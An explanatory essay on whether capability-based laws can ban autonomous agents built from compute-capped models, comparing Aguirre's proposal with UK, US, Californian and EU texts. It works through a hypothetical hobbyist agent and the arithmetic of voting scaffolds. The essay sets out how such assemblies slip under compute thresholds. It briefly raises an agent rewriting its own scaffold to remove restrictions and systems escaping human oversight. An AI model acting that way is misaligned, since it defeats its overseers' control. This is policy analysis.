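# Can a law that defines AI by what it can do prohibit autonomous agents assembled from capped models?

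## What would be banned, and why define it by what it can do?

A capability-based definition identifies an AI system by what it can do, such as pursue a goal for weeks without human direction. An input-based definition identifies a system by what went into it, usually the amount of computing used to train it. Some proposals for AI law combine the two, capping the computing behind AI models and also forbidding highly autonomous general AI or allowing it only under licence. But someone could keep every model under the cap, join several of them with ordinary software, and end up with the kind of agent the law was meant to prevent. Defining the banned system by what it can do once assembled seems the natural solution, and legislators have tried similar wording for guns, chemicals and export goods.

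### Models, agents and scaffolds

An AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Almost every important model today is a neural network, which is essentially a list of billions or trillions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model scores well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and the total for a training run is its training compute. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes arithmetic, so a running model has a speed in FLOP per second.

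A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, lets it act. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model's reply names a tool, such as a web search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the next message, saves notes to a file and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model's output marks the job as finished or the budget runs out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many uncertain steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Its glossary also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. That distinction matters here because an assembled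 agent is a system in which every model may be lawful.

People can assemble an agent without writing a scaffold from scratch or training a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ready-made scaffolding software, including LangGraph for directing several agents, the Model Context Protocol for connecting tools and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol for passing messages. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and the developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Bengio and colleagues put these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

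### Aguirre's caps and tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes a detailed scheme of this kind. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop the development of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI. This is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Aguirre considers "human level" a poor definition of it because people differ and AI is already far above them at some tasks and below them at others. Aguirre instead defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks, and the ability to learn new ones) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert at one thing. GPT-4 was general but,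 by Aguirre's reckoning, neither autonomous nor expert. People are so effective because they combine all three qualities, and a machine that did the same could replace a person outright.

Aguirre proposes that governments set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output, to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and another of 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs, to keep it from operating too quickly. Both are starting figures that regulators could change. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, 10^27 FLOP is enough to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a million times. Such limits are attractive because officials can check them. Advanced AI chips are scarce and expensive, a handful of companies control their supply, and a count of operations leaves little room for dispute.

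When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model that large, and the largest known models still seem to be below the limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a later New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). At Aguirre's opening figure, "capped model" therefore covers most of the strongest models in the world.

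A regulator could lower the cap. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took McCandlish's figure as very bad news for any international agreement that rests on checking compute. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right, but the amount keeps falling. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. At that pace, work that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 10^26 in two and a half years.

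Aguirre sorts systems below the caps into tiers by how many of the three properties they have. A "safety case" in the table is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Condition for training | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
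| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Pre-approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, controllability and a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | No training until states agree to lift the cap | No deployment until states agree to lift the cap |

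The outright prohibition depends on a numerical threshold, while the three capabilities determine who needs a licence. Aguirre makes this distinction deliberately, arguing that definitions of prohibited development "should be as crisp as possible", whereas powerful general AI below the threshold will have grey areas that institutions must manage. RT-3 is a demanding licence for a company with lawyers and a safety team, but it is in effect a ban for a person working alone, who has no prospect of guaranteeing bounded risk to a national authority.

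"Strong" also sets a lower bar than one might expect. Aguirre uses "full AGI" to mean a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no human can do. RT-3 requires only expert-level work on the tasks the system does best, across a broad range if the system is general. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks without significant human oversight.

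### What stays legal

The permitted alternative is tool AI, meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties or that people can reliably control. A capable personal assistant qualifies if its abilities are limited, a self-driving car because it is narrow, and a highly intelligent question-answering system because it leaves any action to its user. For tools that do act by themselves, Aguirre wants the kind of guarantee engineers give, which is a probability of failure with a justification for that figure.

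Aguirre also recommends building large systems out of smaller ones. AI components and conventional software can work together in ways that people can follow, with no single component close to AGI. Only the combined system would be highly general and highly capable, and people would keep strict control of it. Aguirre cites Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" as one example, and thinks compute caps would encourage such designs by making them the practical choice.

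The same building method can also produce the forbidden agent. Aguirre gives odds that AI will reach human level in various abilities it lacked in early 2025 by each of three routes: scaling up current techniques, combining them with other known techniques, or new inventions. For agency, the pursuit of goals through action, the odds are 90% for combination and 5% for scaling. For planning, they are 85% and 10%. Aguirre notes that programmers can already make language models into agents "via wrappers", and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. The recommended composite differs from the dangerous one in that a person still makes the key decisions. In code, the difference can be a single approval step, where the scaffold either waits for somebody to click or carries on.

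### The hobbyist's agent

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model that a company trained with 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of Aguirre's cap, and runs twenty copies of it on rented chips. One copy is the planner, which the scaffold prompts to split a goal into jobs and assign them. A shared database acts as memory, so work can continue beyond any single conversation. The copies can use a web browser, an email account, a place to run code and a payment card with a limit. A few copies only check what the others produce and send back whatever fails.

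The hobbyist lets the system run for six weeks and checks on it every Sunday. It keeps the accounts of a small online shop, negotiates with suppliers, fixes an old piece of software and compiles a survey of soil research. The hobbyist then posts the scaffold on a public code site. The scaffold is a few thousand lines of text and contains no model.

The story is plausible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. We would need evidence to know whether an assembly like the hobbyist's would match experts across a broad range of work. If we assume for now that it would, then it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the next question is what a law would have to name to cover it.

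### Input, component or capability

A law could define what it bans by the computation that goes into it. Aguirre's version is more careful than a simple cap on each model, because it adds up all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every network in a composite. Someone who combined two different models, each trained with 6×10^26 FLOP, would exceed the limit. The hobbyist would not, because all twenty copies come from one training run, which on the natural reading counts once, at 10^26 FLOP. If a regulator counted that run again for every copy, the total would be 2×10^27, which is over the limit, but the hobbyist could then switch to a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP and stay under it, at 8×10^26.

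The speed cap would not stop this system either. Aguirre estimates that a model of GPT-4's class needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text at human speed. Twenty copies would need 2×10^16 to 2×10^17, and even the higher figure is 1/500 of the cap. At Aguirre's rate of about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 10^18 FLOP per second, they would run on 20 to 200 chips. With a more efficient model that Aguirre also cites, about six would be enough. Running the copies for six weeks adds less than 1% to the training compute.

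Harder problems take more compute. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent up to 10^22 FLOP on a puzzle that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching human speed would take something like the full 10^20 FLOP per second. The hobbyist's agent, running at 2×10^17 FLOP per second, could do the same computation in about 14 hours. A speed limit therefore slows an agent without preventing it from doing the work. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a crude proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that it may become largely irrelevant. The ban would then have to be based on risk or capability.

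A law could instead ban a particular component, such as planning software or models above some measured quality. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It also cannot measure what a scaffold adds after training. The hobbyist's agent consists of a lawful model, a database, a browser and a loop, and banning loops and databases would outlaw most software.

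Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" partly closes this gap because it covers what a model could do after a little work. If an ordinary scaffold is enough to make the open-weight model an expert agent, then the model was in RT-3 from the day it was trained, and its developer broke the law before the hobbyist did. But if the phrase is read broadly, few general models would fall outside RT-3. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous even though people were already putting it in scaffolds, so the phrase must refer to scaffolds that work well, but it doesn't specify how well.

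The remaining option is to define the ban by what the finished system can do, regardless of the number of copies, their training history or the origin of the planner. Such a law would cover the hobbyist's agent for the same reason that it would cover a single giant model. But nobody can determine a system's capability from chip purchases, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results may depend substantially on how the tester configures the system. The same twenty copies might therefore count as a tool or as an RT-3 agent, depending on which tools they are given, and the hobbyist may not know which until the system has run for a week. The scaffold on the code site can do nothing until a stranger adds a model, perhaps a better one than the hobbyist had, so lawmakers would have to specify whether a ban on finished systems covers those few thousand lines of code on their own.

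## What do the bans proposed so far say?

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States each introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means AI far more capable than any person. Neither bill relies on Aguirre's three properties, though an American bill from 2025 comes closer. California and the European Union have drafted rules for models built into larger products. Whether the hobbyist would be breaking the law depends on the exact wording of each text.

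### Britain's test of power over the state

A campaign group drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September. The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The central definition hardly changed before September. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes it from the introduced bill with "capability" in place of "capabilities". Other clauses may have changed more.

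Section 2 defines an "AI system" as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to changes around it in ways its developers did not fully specify beforehand. The definition does not mention models, training or computing, so an agent assembled from twenty copies of a model, a database and a loop can count as one system. The scaffold alone probably would not count, because a programmer has specified everything it does.

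Under section 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Autonomy and generality are not part of this test. The hobbyist's agent could do expert work in fifty professions and stay outside the definition, provided it could not stop the authorities from doing their jobs. A narrow program for attacking computer networks might fall inside it, even if a person chose every target. The definition is reasonable for ControlAI's purpose, which was to address systems that could overpower a state, but it is a poor fit for a ban on highly autonomous general AI.

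Sobel has also argued for an amendment with a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The system must act autonomously and be able to do all three things, so this definition would cover less than section 3 does.

### When is an agent independent of people?

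The part of the British draft that comes closest to the hobbyist is section 5, on "precursor skills", which are abilities that suggest a system is getting near to superintelligence. The draft lists four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and other resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently". Under section 5(4), a capability is independent if the system can use it while human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", if people only provide resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter.

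The hobbyist gave the agent a payment card and an email account, which are resources and access. Checking on it every Sunday is hard to describe as meaningful control over six weeks of negotiations with suppliers. The financial skill requires enough control over assets or "revenue-generating activity" to acquire services, infrastructure or staff. An agent that pays a shop's bills and bargains with its suppliers at least comes close to meeting that requirement.

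Section 5(4) also covers the approval click that separates Aguirre's recommended composite from the forbidden agent. If the hobbyist approves every request without reading it, the involvement is perfunctory and the agent is independent. The agent might count as independent even if the user reads every request, because the test is whether the system *could* work with perfunctory involvement, and a scaffold that waits for a click works just as well when nobody reads the requests. This is the most careful treatment of autonomy in any of the bills, but it could classify almost every capable agent with an approval button as independent.

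### Improving, running and publishing an agent

Section 7 of the draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, including work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Having a precursor skill is not itself a crime. But on a literal reading, the hobbyist would commit an offence by adding the checking copies to make the agent better at handling the shop's money, even though the agent is nowhere near able to overpower the police. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and good intentions are not a defence. A company that sells software agents for trading or purchasing would have the same problem. A court might well read the section more narrowly.

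Someone who had no such aim could still be guilty through recklessness. Under Section 8, the work must carry a substantial risk of helping to develop a superintelligence. The person must also have failed to consider the risk properly, or have gone ahead when a reasonable person with "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources" would have stopped. That test is more lenient towards an amateur than a laboratory. But the court must presume a substantial risk if the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, and must consider any test results or warnings that the person ignored.

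Section 9, on deployment and operation, is much narrower, covering only people who intentionally deploy or operate a system that meets the full definition in section 3. The draft is therefore stricter about improving an agent than about running one. A stranger who downloads the hobbyist's scaffold, adds a model and runs the resulting agent for a year commits no offence under section 9 unless the agent could defeat the authorities.

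Automated AI research is a separate offence. If the hobbyist's agent began to redesign its own checking process, and no person had approved each major stage in advance, that work would be a "precursor accelerant" under section 6. Intentionally engaging in it is an offence under section 14, and the maximum sentence is again life imprisonment.

The draft could cover the few thousand lines of code on the public site through section 22, which treats an individual who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed it too. The individual has a defence if they can show that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known, and took "all reasonable steps" to avoid it. A person who has posted code for anyone to copy may find it difficult to show the third. Section 22 applies only if a stranger who copies the code commits an offence first, and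 someone who works wholly outside the United Kingdom doesn't commit one under the draft.

ControlAI considered that capabilities might combine, but addressed this only in a reporting duty. Section 35 requires the Home Secretary to report to Parliament each year on international risks, including the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" that could bring precursor skills to a dangerous level. The offences contain no rule for treating separate parts as a single system, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "system" in section 2.

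The precautions that the draft requires ministers to prescribe mostly concern training. For example, developers would have to filter their data and avoid rewarding a model for precursor skills. The hobbyist trains nothing, so would have little to comply with. The draft does not cap compute, but it requires designated suppliers of AI computing to keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing each one receives and, as far as the supplier knows, its purpose. The hobbyist's rented chips could appear in such a register, although inspectors' powers of entry would not extend to a private home.

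The bill is unlikely to become law. Bills from individual members rarely pass without government support, according to Pinsent Masons, and the government declined to support this one on the day Sobel introduced it. It said the bill was not the "right approach", but left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament set the second reading for 13 November. But ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so the bill's wording may have more influence than the bill itself.

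### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill's title and Sanders' description of it both suggest that it targets a technology that is still far off. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him describing a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently of human control.

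The definition published that day was much broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the plan, defines a superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also includes any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A machine that equals people at many kinds of mental work would meet the first definition without surpassing them or acting independently. The definition therefore covers human-level AI, which Aguirre would license below the compute caps. It also does not specify which humans the machine must match, the problem that led Aguirre to avoid "human level" as a definition.

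The sponsors introduced the full bill on 23 September, and the Senate numbered it S. 5493. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its general definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. If that paraphrase is exact, the sponsors have partly met the objection, because a system that only matches people would no longer qualify. The hobbyist's agent might fall outside that definition, because although it may be excellent at accounts and software, nobody has tested it on most cognitive tasks.

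It is unclear whether adding a scaffold to a model counts as modifying it under the phrase "can easily be modified", because a scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged. If it does, publishing a good enough scaffold could make a lawful open-weight model count as a superintelligence, both for the company that trained it and for everyone with a copy. If it doesn't, the model stays lawful and only the assembled agent can be illegal. Lawmakers could settle this by specifying whether "modified" includes connecting a system to other software.

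The introduced bill contains a second prohibition that makes this question less important. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics and prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. If the hobbyist's open-weight model is as good at hacking as the one that built working attacks on Firefox, the hobbyist may violate the ban just by downloading it, even without building the scaffold.

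Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. The sponsors' press release supports the objection, since it describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed traits. The sponsors may accept this result, because they want to pause advanced development. But a ban on possession goes well beyond a pause on development, and it would apply to ordinary users of open-weight models who have no plans to assemble anything. The bill would prohibit many assembled agents, but only by banning the models they are built from, including models that have many other uses.

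The pause itself depends on compute. It covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and clear rules. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The hobbyist's model exceeds the threshold tenfold, and even the smaller substitute, at 4×10^25, is above it. After the pause, companies would have to get a charter from the department before making or selling advanced AI.

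Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. The September summary also includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. A prosecutor might use "circumvent" against someone who combined several small models to avoid the threshold, but it would be harder to use against the hobbyist, who chose a model because it was free and worked.

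Pinsent Masons thought the plan was unlikely to advance, given the Republican majority and the Trump administration's support for AI development. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the current bill uses this term once and never defines it. A law limited to self-improvement would not affect the hobbyist unless the agent started doing AI research.

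### The 2025 Senate bill

The American definition that best describes an assembled agent comes from two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Their bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, three characteristics together. As Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set them out, the AI:

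- can "enable a device or software to operate autonomously", and to do so effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals
- can enable it to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks
- can enable it to "potentially exhibit" the capacity to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control

The word "enable" lets the definition cover a model that does nothing until somebody puts it in a scaffold, because the model enables the surrounding software to act. A developer could not avoid being covered by arguing that only the loop acts. The definition therefore applies more directly to the component than the British one, which applies to whatever system can do the damage.

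The agent works on the open web for six weeks with a check every Sunday, which seems enough for the autonomy characteristic. It can also run code, so it could rewrite its own scaffold and remove a restriction on what it may do, which might satisfy the third characteristic. Performance across "most domains or tasks" is more doubtful, because the hobbyist has seen the agent handle only a shop, a software repair and a survey of soil research, a small sample of human mental work.

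Even an agent with all three characteristics would not be illegal, because the bill attaches no prohibition or duty to this definition. It uses "artificial superintelligence" to describe what a Department of Energy testing programme should watch for. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation.

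The duties apply to developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The hobbyist's model is not covered because it was trained with exactly 10^26. Developers of covered systems must join the programme and, on request, hand over materials that may include code, training data and weights. Nobody may release such a system without complying, and the penalty for violations is at least $1 million a day.

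Suppose the hobbyist instead used a model trained with 2×10^26 operations. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, and the agent runs an online shop. The hobbyist might therefore count as a developer, depending on whether downloading a copy counts as owning the system, or adding a scaffold counts as substantially modifying it. Someone could also join ten different models trained with 9×10^25 operations each, none of which would exceed the limit. Aguirre would add up their training runs and get 9×10^26, but S. 2938 has no rule for adding them, and it defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool".

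Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of an advanced system, perhaps one based on capabilities. The new definition would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law, so replacing the compute threshold would take almost as much political effort as passing a new act. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025. Both S. 2938 and S. 5493 will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

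### Rules about combination in California and the EU

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, came closest to mentioning assembled agents explicitly. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to "derivatives" of those models, including copies "combined with other software". A model in a scaffold fits that description whether or not the scaffold counts as modifying it.

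The bill, however, placed the duties on the company that trained the original model. Before releasing it, the company had to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of mass casualties and other very serious harms, including harms from derivatives. It therefore had to consider what others might attach to its model. Developers who built on the model had no such duty unless they retrained it using at least 3×10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million. The combination clause also applied only when the underlying model was already above the threshold, so the bill did not cover twenty copies of a smaller model combined with software, however capable the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

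The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It does not ban highly autonomous general AI. It prohibits certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and otherwise sets separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of the hobbyist's model would therefore have to evaluate it and reduce its risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider the model's autonomy and the tools available to it when deciding. This lets officials take account of what a model can do in a scaffold, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider.

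The hobbyist's agent would be an AI system built on that model. The duties that apply to a system depend mainly on its use. They are strict in areas such as hiring and credit, but few apply to an agent that runs a shop. The hobbyist might have to ensure that suppliers know they are dealing with an AI, but the agent's ability to work for six weeks without direction would not by itself put it in a stricter category.

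Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Although this test refers to capabilities, the guidelines' numerical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the hobbyist's model, that would be about 3.3×10^25 operations of further training. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute, so the hobbyist could greatly change what the model can do and stay far below the threshold.

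The table shows who and what each text would apply to, on its most natural reading. "Assembler" means the person who joins the parts, and "operator" means the person who runs the finished agent.

| Text and status | Model | Scaffold alone | Assembler | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Superintelligence Security Bill, draft of May 2026 (introduced in September; government opposed) | Banned only if it can itself defeat the authorities; training precautions apply more widely | No, but publishing it may count as taking part in another person's offence | Yes, if the work is designed to improve a precursor skill, or is reckless | Only for intentionally running a system that meets the full definition |
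| Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493 (introduced September 2026) | Yes, if it meets the definition or has one precursor trait; the pause starts at 10^25 operations | Probably not | Yes, for developing a banned system | Yes, for possessing or deploying one |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (in committee since September 2025) | Testing duties above 10^26 operations; no ban on superintelligence | No | Only if the person "owns" or "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold | Only on the same condition |
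| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Yes, above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Only once combined with a covered model, and then through the model's developer | No, unless the person also retrains the model on a very large scale | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | No | Some duties as provider of a system, depending mainly on its use | Some duties, mainly for high-risk uses |

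## Can capped models be assembled into a highly autonomous general agent?

These bills affect the hobbyist only if twenty copies of a lawful model in a scaffold can match experts across a broad range of tasks. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the model may be one of the strongest in the world, and a plain loop with a few tools makes it a capable agent. Under a limit a hundred or a thousand times lower, the model would be weaker, and the scaffold would have to make up the difference. How well it could do that varies greatly with the kind of task.

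### What a scaffold adds

Suppose the hobbyist asks for the survey of soil research. The planner copy splits the work into jobs, such as finding papers, extracting each paper's results and comparing them. Every other copy receives only the text it needs for its job. This helps because models become less reliable as their input grows, particularly when much of it is irrelevant.

Tools let a model look up or calculate what it would otherwise guess. A model that sometimes makes mistakes when adding a column of figures can write a short program that adds it correctly every time. The shared database serves as memory, so a six-week task can be split into many thousands of one-minute calls.

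The scaffold can also try the same job several times. Models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The scaffold still has to pick out a successful one. It can run tests on code, or have another copy of the model compare each claim in a summary with the source. Where neither is possible, it can take a vote among the copies.

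Adding components to a model does not always improve its performance. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares a plain loop with one in which the model also kept notes on long tasks. The notes helped none of the ten models and made six worse. Writing and rereading notes is extra work, so memory probably helps only when a task involves more than the model can take in at once.

### The arithmetic of voting

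If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, it gets all s steps right with probability p^s. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. The chance is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps and effectively zero for a million.

Now suppose that the scaffold asks for each step repeatedly and accepts the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins the step, and the chance of completing all s steps is

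(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds of getting each step right are 99^3 to 1, or roughly a million to one, which gives a 36% chance of a perfect run over a million steps. With k = 4, which takes only about four votes per step, the odds are about 96 million to one and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%.

The table applies the same formula to less accurate models on a million-step task.

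| Chance that a vote is right | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

On these assumptions, a model that is wrong 10% of the time can do the same work as one that is wrong 0.1% of the time, using a little over three times as many calls. This suggests that a law that relies on capping individual models would do little to limit agents assembled from them.

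It depends on two assumptions, however. One is that errors are independent, so a model that gets a step wrong once will probably get it right next time. Suppose one confusing step among the million is one the model gets right only 40% of the time. With k = 4, the right answer wins that step about 16% of the time, so the whole task fails at least five times in six. Raising k to 10 reduces the right answer's chance to under 2%, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

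The other assumption is that someone can specify the steps of the work in advance, and that the scaffold can compare different answers to each step. Entries in the shop's accounts fit this well, but a negotiation with a supplier doesn't. No two drafts of an email will match word for word, and nobody can take back a bad offer and vote again.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier researchers had found that leading models could usually write out the full solution for five or six disks, but almost never for many more. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

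The team gave each call to the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes. The scaffold also discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or broke the required format, because the team had noticed that rambling and badly formatted answers were more often wrong. The system made all million moves correctly.

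The errors were nearly, but not entirely, independent. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, more steps began with two wrong votes than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Throwing away suspect answers reduced the number of shared errors, and the team thinks this may be essential on longer tasks.

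The experiment shows that a small model can carry out a known procedure for as long as anyone likes, but not that it could have worked out the procedure itself. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy, to separate execution from what they call insight, and a program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle. They have since let agents vote on how to split up a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but splitting up a multiplication is much easier than deciding what a survey of soil research should cover.

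### When a team beats a single agent

Most real tasks fall between the puzzle and the negotiation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google-led study, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total reasoning budget.

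On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score by 81%, from 0.349 to 0.631. One agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

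Across all the tasks and teams, the average effect was a loss of 0.3%. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone, since there was less left to gain and coordination took as much work as before. Of the study's results, this pattern held up best in statistical tests. It suggests that the stronger a capped model is, the less its user gains by running it as a team.

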